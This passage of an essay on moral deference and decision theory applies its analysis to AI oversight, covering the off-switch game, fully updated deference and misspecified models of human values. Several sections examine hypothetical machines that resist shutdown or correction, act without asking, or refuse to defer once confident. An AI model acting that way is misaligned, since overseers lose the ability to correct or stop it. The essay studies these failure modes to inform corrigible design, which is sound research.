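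Two such evenings could still be worth something together, like the foundation's two unreliable sources. If each might add or subtract one point, the score has a one in four chance of ending at 14, so the pair is worth 0.05 units, or £500. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore measures a computation's value as the improvement from performing it and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

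Working out what a line of thought is worth also takes thought. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), a good reasoner who tries to choose every computation perfectly will often do worse than one who does not try, because both reach the same answer but the first spends more effort. Giving some thought to which computations are worthwhile can be better than either extreme. The trustee needs only a rough idea of whether any line of thought she has not yet followed could change her mind. Even if none could, other people may have noticed something she has missed.

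### Taking someone's word for it

Asking someone else about morality itself is more controversial than asking a surveyor about a roof. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, reviews the dispute, which centres on what she calls pure moral testimony, a moral claim given without reasons. An adviser gives the trustee pure moral testimony if he tells her that the library is the better cause but doesn't explain why. Many philosophers find it odd to believe him on that basis. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers ethical questions as readily as a map app gives directions. He thinks that relying on it would be a poor way to form moral beliefs, even if moral truths are objective and some people know them.

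Writers on this subject often use "deference" to mean adopting someone else's belief. Howell calls this doxastic deference and distinguishes it from active deference, in which a person acts as though someone else were right without necessarily believing it. The trustee could adopt her adviser's belief and still keep the final say, so Howell's argument against doxastic deference doesn't necessarily count against letting someone else choose.

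Hills thinks that people who borrow moral answers lack moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. A person who understands why the library is the better cause can follow an explanation of it, put it in her own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. Someone who has only heard the verdict may know that it is true but be unable to say whether the same reasons favour an archive over a clinic. Hills also argues that acting on testimony lacks moral worth, which requires doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to acts rightly, but not for those reasons. Howell's own objection concerns character. A belief taken on trust may come without the feelings and motives that normally go with it, and may have little connection with the person's other beliefs.

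In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a moral duty, other things being equal, to minimize their risk of doing wrong. If a moral expert is available, that duty can make deferring to the expert admirable and even obligatory. Enoch agrees that moral deference seems fishy. He thinks this is because the emotions connected with moral judgement usually respond to particular good and bad things, such as a patient's pain, and someone who knows only that an act is right has no such thing to respond to.

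The two sides disagree less about what to do than this suggests. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2013) accepts that testimony gives knowledge without understanding, but replies that this makes relying on it less than ideal at most. People would not necessarily do better, even in terms of understanding, by ignoring reliable testimony. Hills grants much of this. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who cannot stop should not drink the first. Likewise, some people who lack moral understanding would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Howell, too, thinks it may almost always be right to defer when the only other way to learn a moral truth is burdensome. He finds fault with the person for needing to defer, but thinks the act itself may be blameless.

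Most of these objections don't apply to an agent who only wants to choose the better option. Moral worth and virtue concern how she comes to act, while D, the difference in choiceworthiness between the projects, concerns what she chooses. If she thinks her own character is also at stake, she can count any damage to it against asking. Understanding matters to her because it would help with later decisions, which is the first reason Hills gives for valuing it. A foundation that makes grants every year therefore has more reason to want explanations than a trustee with a single bequest.

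Objections about reliability do matter to the trustee, because the value of a verdict depends on how likely it is to be right. Nobody accredits moral experts, and their records are hard to check. To know whether an adviser has judged well, she must know the right answers herself, and then she seems not to need him. Howell replies that she can test him on cases she can judge and rely on him in others. Hills adds that he need not be right about everything, as long as he is right about this question. Hills also reports Paulina Sliwa's view that trusting a source on whether to eat meat is unreasonable simply because the question is so disputed, as it would be for an equally disputed question outside morality. But Howell points out that disagreement also casts doubt on a person's own moral intuitions, so it is not a reason to prefer one's own opinion to testimony.

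The trustee's options are so close that an adviser need only be right more than about 54 per cent of the time to be worth following, but she cannot assume that her adviser is even that reliable. On the ignorance reading, hard comparisons are cases in which careful people fail to find the answer, and her adviser may fail too.

How much the trustee can learn also depends on the kind of advice she seeks. Howell distinguishes three kinds of moral deference. In empirical deference, the asker relies on the adviser's knowledge of non-moral facts. In derivative deference, the adviser works out what the asker's own values imply. In foundational deference, the asker takes on a value she did not hold before. Howell finds empirical deference harmless and foundational deference the most troubling. But the trustee already has the facts, and an adviser who applies the trustee's values can tell her little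 that she would not learn by thinking longer. Learning whether heritage counts most was worth 2.4 of the 2.6 units available to her. That is a question about which values are correct, so the advice that could help her most involves foundational deference.

An adviser can give his reasons as well as his verdict. Kenneth Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can give moral understanding when speaker and hearer work together, but not when the hearer merely defers. Explaining takes longer, but it also gives the trustee better evidence for her decision, because she can see how strongly the adviser favours one project and whether his case rests on an argument she has already taken into account.

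### The off-switch game

The best-known formal argument for letting someone else decide comes from research on AI systems. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose utility to her is U, and it has three choices:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
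- It can do nothing by switching itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

In the basic game the human knows whether U is positive and lets the robot act only if U is at least zero. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. The robot has to compare

value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)]

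value of its best choice without waiting = max(E[U], 0)

The first is never smaller than the second, because the human can stop the action exactly when it would do harm. It is strictly larger if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. This is the central theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They note that it is exactly analogous to the theorem that information has non-negative value, and that it holds even if the robot is highly confident that its action is good.

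The trustee can take the robot's place, with funding the hospice as the action, funding the library as the fallback, and D replacing U. If someone knew for certain which project was better and wanted what she wants, deferring to him would be worth 2.6 units to her, the same as learning the truth herself. She would lose nothing by giving up the power to overrule him, since she would never want to use it.

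The argument depends on a link between the human's response and the value of the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a person at the switch with a bolt of lightning. If lightning is just as likely to strike the switch when the action is good as when it is bad, waiting yields a fraction of the action's expected utility, so either acting or stopping is always at least as good as waiting.

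Russell, one of the designers of the game, gives a numerical example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Rob is an AI assistant that could book an expensive hotel for Alice. By Rob's estimate, the utility of the booking to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range, and doing nothing yields 0. If Rob asks Alice to decide, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will approve, with an average utility of 30, and a 40 per cent chance that she will refuse, which yields 0. Deferring therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 units come from avoiding the bad bookings, which have a probability of 0.4 and an average utility of −20.

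### When the person who decides makes mistakes

Neth lists several ways Alice's reply could mislead Rob. Rob might mishear her over a noisy line, or she might be lying for strategic reasons or deceiving herself about what she wants. His example uses a second hotel, whose utility to Alice lies between −10 and 90. Booking it at once is worth 40. If Alice never errs, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a unit more.

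Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. Let G be the expected gain from the cases in which booking is good, and L the expected loss from those in which it is bad. Booking at once yields G − L. Deferring yields (1 − e)G − eL, because Alice's mistakes block some good bookings and let through some bad ones. If booking is at least as good as doing nothing, deferring is better only when

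e < L / (G + L)

| Case | G | L | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring without errors | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Hotel, −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| The trustee's projects | 3 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 3 | 46% |

With the second hotel, Rob books without asking if Alice is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. With the first, the threshold is about 31 per cent. The trustee's error limit of 46 per cent is the same condition as the 54 per cent accuracy she needs from an adviser.

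For the second hotel, at an error rate of 2 per cent, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, so Rob should not defer. But suppose Rob could hear Alice's answer and then choose for itself. After a refusal it would still put the expected utility of booking at about 2.8, because she would probably have liked the hotel and her refusal might be a mistake. Rob would therefore book whatever she said, and listening would be worth exactly 40, the same as booking at once. This agrees with Good's theorem, which concerns an agent who learns something and keeps all her options, whereas an agent who defers gives up the option of acting against the answer. Neth also concludes that valuing information and being willing to defer are different things, even though they look the same in the original off-switch game.

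The trustee's bell curve, with its standard deviation of 10 units, shows when the difference matters. Suppose again that her adviser's estimate of D has a correlation of 0.3 with the truth. He favours whichever project is ahead on his estimate, ignoring everything she knows. She can choose after reading his full report, choose after hearing only his verdict, or let him decide.

| Expected lead of the hospice | Value of his full report | Value of hearing his verdict | Value of deferring to him |
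|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0 | −1.02 |

When the projects are close, she would follow the adviser's verdict anyway, so she loses nothing by making it binding. At a lead of one unit, the full report is worth 0.05 units more than deferring, or £500. If reading and weighing the report would take more than £500 worth of her time, she may as well let him decide. Deferring becomes harmful once the hospice's expected lead passes about 2.5 units, because he would then overturn too many good choices. In a hard comparison, where neither option has much of an expected lead, asking and deferring usually differ little in value.

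The figures for deferring come from a formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove for bell-curve uncertainty with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

value of deferring = σ² × (average sensitivity of permission to value) − |μ| × (probability of a correction)

The sensitivity is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to permit an action as its utility rises. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's own best guess. Uncertainty makes deferring more attractive, and a strong prior opinion makes it less so. For example, it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has little idea when to stop it.

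Neth's threshold assumes that Alice is equally likely to err whether the stakes are high or low. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a human who errs mainly when the stakes are low. Suppose that Alice flips a coin about the second hotel whenever its utility to her is within 2 units of zero, and otherwise answers correctly. She then makes a mistake 2 per cent of the time, well over Neth's limit. But each mistake loses so little utility that deferring is still worth 40.48, so Rob should defer.

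Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use a similar model, in which a person is more likely to choose wrongly the closer two options are in utility. They prove that a machine assisting such a person will remain under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about her utility instead of relying on a single best estimate. Their model would fit a trustee choosing between two tins of tomatoes better than one choosing between the hospice and the library, because on the ignorance reading one of those projects may be far better than the other, and her adviser could make a serious mistake.

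Neth mainly worries about relying on a machine's judgment of its own plans. If people sometimes send misleading signals, whether a machine that is uncertain about human preferences defers to them depends on the probabilities it starts with. Those may be as hard for designers to get right as the preferences themselves. The off-switch game had seemed to remove the need to specify those preferences correctly, because an uncertain machine would always defer. A machine that is wrongly confident in a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange might carry it out without asking, or might ask, be refused and go ahead anyway. People who fear this kind of error have a reason to want binding deference, even where the machine's own calculation favours leaving the choice to the machine.

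Neth shows that deference is not guaranteed, and he thinks misleading signals are common enough to make failures a practical risk. The risk varies greatly from case to case, as the table of hotels and projects indicates. It is greatest when an agent is nearly sure of its plan and small when the agent is close to indifferent.

Designers could make a machine defer more by making it more uncertain, but in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it worse at choosing what to propose, especially when it has many possible actions. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, a machine instead learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. It may come to defer because deferring has been rewarded, without representing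 any doubt about what people want.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the basic off-switch game the human knows everything relevant, but real advisers and supervisors do not. For example, the trustee has visited both projects, while an expert in ethics may never have seen either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) studies what happens when a machine and a human want the same thing but each has private information.

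In their main example a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has written code that suits only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
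|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she can't tell from the request which code it has written. If her computer runs version 1.0, she would lose 1 unit on average by approving, so she refuses. If it runs version 2.0, she would gain 2 on average, so she approves. The expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. She then knows that any request is about code for version 2.0, and she approves only if her computer runs that version. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4. So even a machine that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without her permission.

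Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if its information adds nothing to what the human knows. If the human's information adds nothing to the machine's, the machine never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human better information can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person knows only the first digit of her version number, the assistant always asks. If she knows the full number, the best plan has the assistant run one type of code without asking.

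Full communication solves the problem. If the assistant can report which code it has written, the person can approve exactly the two combinations with positive payoffs. The expected payoff is then 2, and the assistant can always defer. Likewise, the trustee should tell her adviser everything she has learned about the hospice and the library before she lets him decide.

Limited communication can have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the machine more messages to choose from makes it defer less often. The invented game below shows how. A machine observes X, Y or Z, a human observes 1, 2 or 3, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The figures are the payoffs if the machine acts.

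| | Machine observes X | Machine observes Y | Machine observes Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human observes 1 | +3 | +5 | −3 |
| Human observes 2 | +3 | −3 | +5 |
| Human observes 3 | −2 | −5 | −5 |

If the machine can send no message, its best policy is always to defer. The human approves if she has observed 1 or 2 and refuses if she has observed 3, for an expected payoff of 10/9. If the machine can attach one of two messages to its request and always defers, it does best to use one message for Y and the other for X and Z, or one for Z and the other for X and Y. Either way, the expected payoff is 13/9. The payoff rises to 14/9 if the machine acts without asking when it observes X, which is usually safe, and uses the two messages to tell the human whether it has observed Y or Z. It then defers in only two cases out of three. With a third message, it could always defer, report exactly what it observed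 and obtain 16/9.

In all these games, the machine bypasses the human only when doing so raises their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues caution that this payoff may not capture everything a person cares about. If it does not, she may want the machine to defer more often than its best policy requires.

Deference can also fail when the human would not act on information the machine has. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket will give way if it fetches an item. Its supervisor cannot see this and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of such a hazard. Fetching the item would lose 840 units if there is a hazard and gain 430 otherwise. She therefore values the action at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 units and would approve it if the robot asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100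 units, and the robot expects her to approve, so it goes ahead without asking and the stack falls into the aisle. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, a request would alert her to the danger and she would stop the robot. Tong calculates that this understanding would be worth 96 units on average, after deducting the penalty for asking and allowing for the robot's uncertainty about what she values.

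## Why a confident agent stops deferring

The warehouse robot went ahead without asking because it expected its supervisor to say yes. An agent may also stop asking because it is sure which option is better, or because it thinks it can't learn anything more from anyone's answer. Both possibilities matter to people who want machines to stay under human control, because a machine that defers only because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned what it can.

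### Precision and confidence

A credence can be precise without being confident. It is precise if it is a single number instead of a range. A trustee who thinks it exactly 50 per cent likely that the hospice is better has a precise credence, but she is about as unsure what to do as she could be, so she has a strong reason to ask.

That reason fades when one project is far ahead. If her uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 units, the formula for the value of perfect information gives:

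| Expected lead of the hospice | Chance that the library is better | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.99 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 20 | 2.3% | 0.085 |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.004 |

At a lead of 20 units, she still has about a 1 in 44 chance of funding the wrong project, but certainty is worth only about £850 to her. At a lead of 30 units, it is worth about £38, so a short conversation with an adviser would probably cost more than she could gain from it.

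A high probability of being right doesn't always remove the reason to defer. The head of the foundation was 99 per cent sure that hens do not count morally, but perfect information was still worth $3.7 million to her because the unlikely mistake would have been enormous. When uncertainty follows a bell curve, large mistakes are much rarer than small ones, so the value of asking falls quickly as the favoured option's lead grows. An agent has little reason to ask when its expected loss from being wrong is small, and that loss depends on the size of the possible mistakes as well as their probability.

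The reason to defer can also disappear while the two projects still seem equally good, as it did for the trustee who had already heard everything anyone had to say about hospices and libraries. An agent that learns quickly from people will reach this point sooner.

### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this undermines the plan of keeping machines under control by making them uncertain about their goals. He and his colleagues call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, illustrates it with an example. A machine's goal is to make whatever people want, and it considers three possibilities equally likely: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer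 screams and lunges for the off switch.

The machine now rules out blue paperclips. If it picks one of the other two theories, it has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and if it makes half of each product, it is sure of half the possible value. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want. Even if people are less capable than the machine, this is better as long as they would achieve more than half of what the machine could if it knew the answer. So far, uncertainty leads the machine to accept being switched off, as in the off-switch game.

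But the machine could also resist the programmer, stay on, find out which theory is correct and then act on it. Suppose complete success is worth 1, guessing is worth 0.5, shutting down and leaving people to themselves is worth 0.6, and resisting and learning is worth 0.95 after allowing for delay and the risk of failure. Shutdown then beats guessing, but learning beats shutdown. The machine's uncertainty gives it a reason to prefer people's judgement to its own present guess, but not to the judgement it could reach after learning from them.

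Without the paperclips, the argument runs as follows:

1. The agent does not know which of several goals is right, but it believes that people's behaviour is evidence about this.
2. It gathers that evidence for as long as the evidence is worth more than it costs.
3. Some uncertainty remains that no available evidence would reduce. The agent averages over it, weighting each goal by its final credence.
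4. Since no more evidence will change the weights, the agent now acts as if it had a single fixed goal.
5. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction whenever it expects people to serve that goal less well than it would.
6. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist correction now, so that it will still be running when it has finished learning.

The fourth step follows from the way expected choiceworthiness works. Averaging over her three moral views, the trustee scores the hospice at 7.6 and the library at 7.2. Someone certain of a single view that gives the same scores would make the same choice. Unlike that person, the trustee could still change her credences, and therefore her scores, in response to an argument or objection. If nothing will ever change her credences, her uncertainty has no further effect on what she does.

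The sixth step depends on what the agent can do. If an attempt to resist would probably fail, so that resisting and learning were worth only 0.55 in the example, the machine would accept shutdown. The argument therefore worries people most about machines more capable than themselves.

Designers would not block the argument by making the agent believe that it can't learn the right goal from people, because a person's decision to switch it off would then carry no information about that goal, and the agent would have no reason to defer. Deference requires that people's choices track the right answer, and an agent that believes they do will expect to learn from them.

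### Large doubts that give no reason to ask

Hard comparisons fit this pattern well. Suppose an AI system has to make the trustee's choice. It initially expects the two projects to be equally valuable, with a standard deviation of 10 units on the difference between them, and it can consult everyone who has thought seriously about hospices and libraries. Their combined opinion has a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. Consulting them is worth 2.39 units, or about £24,000, so the system has a strong reason to ask.

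Suppose that after hearing all the opinions, the system gives the hospice an expected lead of 3 units, and its standard deviation has fallen only from 10 units to 8. The library still has a 35 per cent chance of being better. Certainty would be worth 1.91 units, but nobody can provide it, and another opinion of the same kind is worth nothing. If a person now tells the system to fund the library and gives no new reason, it will calculate that obeying loses 3 units on average. It therefore has a reason to refuse, despite the substantial chance that it is wrong about the projects.

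If the question were easier and people's opinions had a correlation of 0.99 with the truth, the system would stop asking when its standard deviation was about 1.4 units. An option that was ahead by 3 units would then almost certainly be the better one. The opinions of people who have failed to settle a hard comparison are unlikely to be that informative. On the ignorance reading, an agent is therefore likely to run out of useful questions while it is still very uncertain.

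This is fine for a trustee acting alone, because she has to choose somehow and nobody could have helped her avoid the remaining risk. It is harder to justify for a machine acting for other people, because they might want a say in what happens when nobody knows the answer. Some might prefer the option that is easier to reverse. If their wishes matter only as evidence about which project is better, the machine has no further use for those wishes once it has learned what they show.

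### Can the agent be wrong beyond correction?

The blog post also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, the leading advocate of assistance games. In these games, which include the off-switch game, a machine pursues a person's goals while learning what they are. Russell replies that such a machine starts with a broad range of possible goals and gradually narrows it. As long as it can learn more, it will tend to act cautiously and ask permission. He adds that staying on to observe is an action the machine could propose. He doesn't see the problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, for example by blocking a railway line, the machine cannot be certain that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask.

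Yudkowsky answers that the machine doesn't need to be certain before it stops exploring. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, and it can predict when that will happen. This seems right, since the system choosing between the hospice and the library stopped with a 35 per cent chance of error. But his answer doesn't show that the machine will then do anything terrible, because that depends on what it has learned.

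Russell objects that the paperclip example makes the absurd assumption that the machine gives no credence to any goal people actually have. If its range of goals excluded the true one but included another that differed by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value, probably far more than they would achieve without the machine.

How reassuring this is depends on what "differs by 0.1 per cent" means. If the learned goal's score for every outcome is off by at most 0.1 per cent of the full range of value, the outcome it ranks highest can be worse than the best one by at most 0.2 per cent of that range, since the first may be overrated by 0.1 and the second underrated by 0.1. In that case Russell's conclusion is roughly right. But if the error is small only on average, there is no such limit. A capable machine searches for the outcome that scores highest on its goal,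 and that may be one of the few outcomes whose scores are far too high. Yudkowsky fears this kind of failure. He thinks that under any learning rule anyone can now state, the machine's final average would be far from what people value.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach also reply that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. Suppose the machine refuses to shut down because it expects to serve people's real goals better by staying on. If it is right, people would be worse off if it obeyed. If it is wrong, the fault lies in its beliefs. It may have started by giving no credence to the true goal, or its code may contain an error, and faults like these would undermine almost any approach to AI safety. They conclude that a well-specified learner can safely stop deferring.

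Critics can accept nearly all of this and still think the approach fails. People want a machine that accepts correction because they doubt they can specify the learner well. The machine's uncertainty was supposed to protect them against their own mistakes, but in the long run it does so only if the machine has a procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Nobody has such a procedure, and more data may not supply one, because what people do reflects their errors as well as their values. For example, everything the trustee has ever done could fit both the theory that she values libraries highly and chooses well, and the theory that she values hospices more but is sentimental about old books.

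Russell compares writing a rule for learning human values to writing a square-root algorithm, which is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number and counts as real progress. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct rule would probably be far simpler than a full description of human values. But he objects that if the designers left a line out, the finished machine would not let them put it back. The blog post concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether a machine could end up with a model of human values that is wrong and cannot be corrected.

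A more modest defence of uncertainty is that a machine may take a long time to learn everything it can, and until then it has a reason to ask. Researchers could use that time to improve its model of human values. This defence is plausible for machines that cannot yet predict their own later views or resist correction effectively. It is weaker for a machine that can do both, because of the sixth step in Yudkowsky's argument.

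### Misspecified models of human values

Whether people can correct a confident machine depends on how it explains their objections. Suppose a machine is 99.9 per cent sure that its plan is good, and thinks that people object to 95 per cent of bad plans and 5 per cent of good ones. After one objection it is still 98 per cent sure. After a second it is 73 per cent sure, and after a third only 13 per cent. So even a very confident machine can change its mind quickly if it treats each objection as independent evidence.

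Now suppose the machine believes instead that all objections to good plans come from a single prejudice, so that anyone who objects once will object every time. The first objection has the same effect as before, but the second and third have none, and the machine remains 98 per cent sure that the plan is good. If it had started out certain that the plan was good, no number of objections would have changed its mind. A model is misspecified if it leaves out the truth or misdescribes how people make mistakes.

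In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and colleagues found that when a person makes mistakes, a robot that works out her preferences can serve her better than one that follows every order. This advantage depends on the robot having a good model of her. If the model left out things she cared about, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. They suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

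Ryan Carey was more pessimistic in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). CIRL is an older name for assistance games. He described cases where programmers' errors about the possible goals remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He recommended looking for designs where shutdown depends on one small component that people have checked, so that shutdown would still work if the machine's model of human values were wrong.

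### Learners that keep only a best guess

An agent can also act with complete confidence because its designers never gave it a way to represent doubt. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, study this by including the learning process in the game. In their example, a cook who wants a good risotto compares pairs of recipes that differ in the amount of butter and sends the comparisons to a robot. The robot starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over all the curves that might relate butter to taste, and updates this distribution using her comparisons. When it then considers a new recipe, it can use it at once, keep to the best one she already knows, or let her choose.

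The cook's judgement is noisy, so she sometimes picks the worse of two recipes, mostly when they are close. The results depend on whether she errs and whether the robot is uncertain about her tastes:

| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cook never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Cook sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if its expected value is at least as high as that of the alternatives |

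If the cook sometimes errs, the robot will defer only if it is uncertain. For example, suppose it is sure that the new recipe is better by 1 unit, and the noise in her judgment of each recipe has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The robot expects her to choose correctly 76 per cent of the time, so letting her choose is worth 0.76 units more than keeping the old recipe, while using the new one at once is worth 1 unit more. The proof requires only that the robot treat its estimate as certain, so a robot with a badly wrong estimate would also refuse to defer.

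Benavoli and colleagues interpret a refusal to defer as the robot disabling its off switch. That is a strong reading, since the cook may still be able to stop a robot that uses a recipe without asking. But the robot has removed the cook's chance to object before it acts, which is what the off-switch game is about.

If there is any penalty for asking, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a cook who never errs, because it doesn't expect her answer to improve on its plan. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected improvement is at least as large as the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a machine for communicating with them. That advice helps only while the machine still expects to learn something. A £1 fee would stop the system that has consulted everyone about the hospice and the library from asking again, but removing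 the fee would only make it indifferent to asking.

They also consider a cook who cannot tell some recipes apart. She reliably picks the better recipe if the two differ in utility by more than a fixed threshold, and otherwise she returns both. Deferring then has two possible payoffs, one for each recipe, and Benavoli and colleagues subtract a penalty from both because her answer is imprecise. Their results are:

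- If the robot has no uncertainty, it should not defer on a pair that she cannot tell apart. On any other pair, deferring is as good as the best alternative.
- If the robot is uncertain, the answer depends on how it compares a pair of payoffs with a single one. A strict criterion allows it to defer only if the lower of the two expected payoffs is at least as high as the best alternative. A lenient criterion requires this only of the higher one.

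The first result depends partly on assuming a penalty for indecision. Without that penalty, a robot that is certain and uses the lenient criterion would rate deferring on an indistinguishable pair as highly as choosing the better recipe itself.

A more serious problem is that this cook gets stuck only on options of nearly equal utility, like a shopper comparing two tins of tomatoes. When she returns both, the robot learns that little is at stake. A robot that applied this model to the trustee would take her indecision as evidence that the choice between the hospice and the library hardly matters. Its model of her would be misspecified, and it would see little reason to ask her just when the answer might be very valuable.

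In another version, the cook has several utilities, such as taste and healthiness. The results are much the same as before if one recipe is better in every respect, but if each recipe is better in some respect, the robot has no complete ranking to follow and remains undecided. Benavoli and colleagues expect that a robot estimating several utilities would be more uncertain and therefore defer more often, but they do not prove it.

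They then simulated 1,000 games. In each one they drew a utility curve at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it and gave these to four kinds of learner. One learner kept only its best estimate of the curve, which they treated as equivalent to an ordinary neural network. The other three kept a probability distribution, with different degrees of approximation. The learner with a single estimate never deferred. The other three made broadly similar decisions, and the most exact came closest to the optimal ones.

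The theorem had already guaranteed that the first learner would never defer, so the more informative result is that rough approximations of uncertainty did almost as well as careful ones. However, we can learn little about misspecification from the simulations, because the model assumes that the person and the robot both know the distribution her tastes come from. The robot therefore never faces a person whose tastes it had ruled out. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold in practice and leave the choice of a starting distribution to future work. Their results support giving machines a way to represent doubt, but don't show that the doubt will last or be about the right things.

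### Deference that does not depend on doubt

If uncertainty can run out, designers may want machines to defer for some other reason as well. OpenAI moved in this direction on 29 October 2026, when it published a new version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new version with the previous one, describes an added principle on human oversight. The principle requires models to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop them. A model that disagrees with such a decision should raise its concerns through legitimate channels. The principle belongs to the highest level of the document, which no instruction in a conversation can override.

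The principle rests partly on fallibility. According to it, a model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident, and does not take priority over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it. A well-calibrated agent has already allowed for its own fallibility in its credences, so a reminder that it could be wrong gives it no new reason to defer. The principle therefore makes more sense as an expression of the designers' doubts about the agent than as an appeal to the agent's own uncertainty.

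Suppose that a machine would gain 1 unit by overriding its supervisors if its model of human values is sound, and lose 50 units if it is not. The machine puts the probability of a faulty model at 0.1 per cent, so it expects to gain about 0.95 units. Its designers put the probability at 10 per cent, so they expect it to lose 4.1 units. Because they doubt the machine's calculation, they can't rely on it to keep the machine in check, and they have a reason to want a rule that applies whatever the machine concludes.

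The Model Spec also gives a reason for deference that would hold even if the machine's model were perfect. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. It may point out that a user could come to regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". On this view, even a fully updated agent that predicted people's decisions perfectly would have to let them decide, because their choice matters for more than the information it gives the agent. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published a month later, presents human control as a core belief of the company.

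Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, though Mowshowitz notes that the constitution puts more emphasis on character and virtue than the Model Spec, which puts more on rules. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and says this priority should not depend on Claude being uncertain about its own judgement. One reason Anthropic gives is that training may leave a model with flawed values that it does not notice. Another is that people do not have the same evidence as the model, so it should behave in a way they can trust even when it has good grounds for disagreeing with them.

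Stating a reason does not guarantee that a model will act on it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Whether a confident machine defers also depends on the form of its commitment. It could treat human control as one value among others, worth, say, 5 units whenever people make the decision themselves. It would then fund the library on request if the hospice's expected lead was less than 5 units, and refuse if the lead was greater. Under a strict rule it would comply however large the lead, which protects people from the machine's confident mistakes but obliges it to carry out some of their own. In a hard comparison, the expected loss from complying is usually small by the machine's own estimate. In the example, the system that had consulted everyone would expect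 to lose 3 units by funding the library, and the trustee, whose credences gave the hospice a lead of 0.4 units, would expect to lose only £4,000.

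## Whether imprecise credences keep the agent asking

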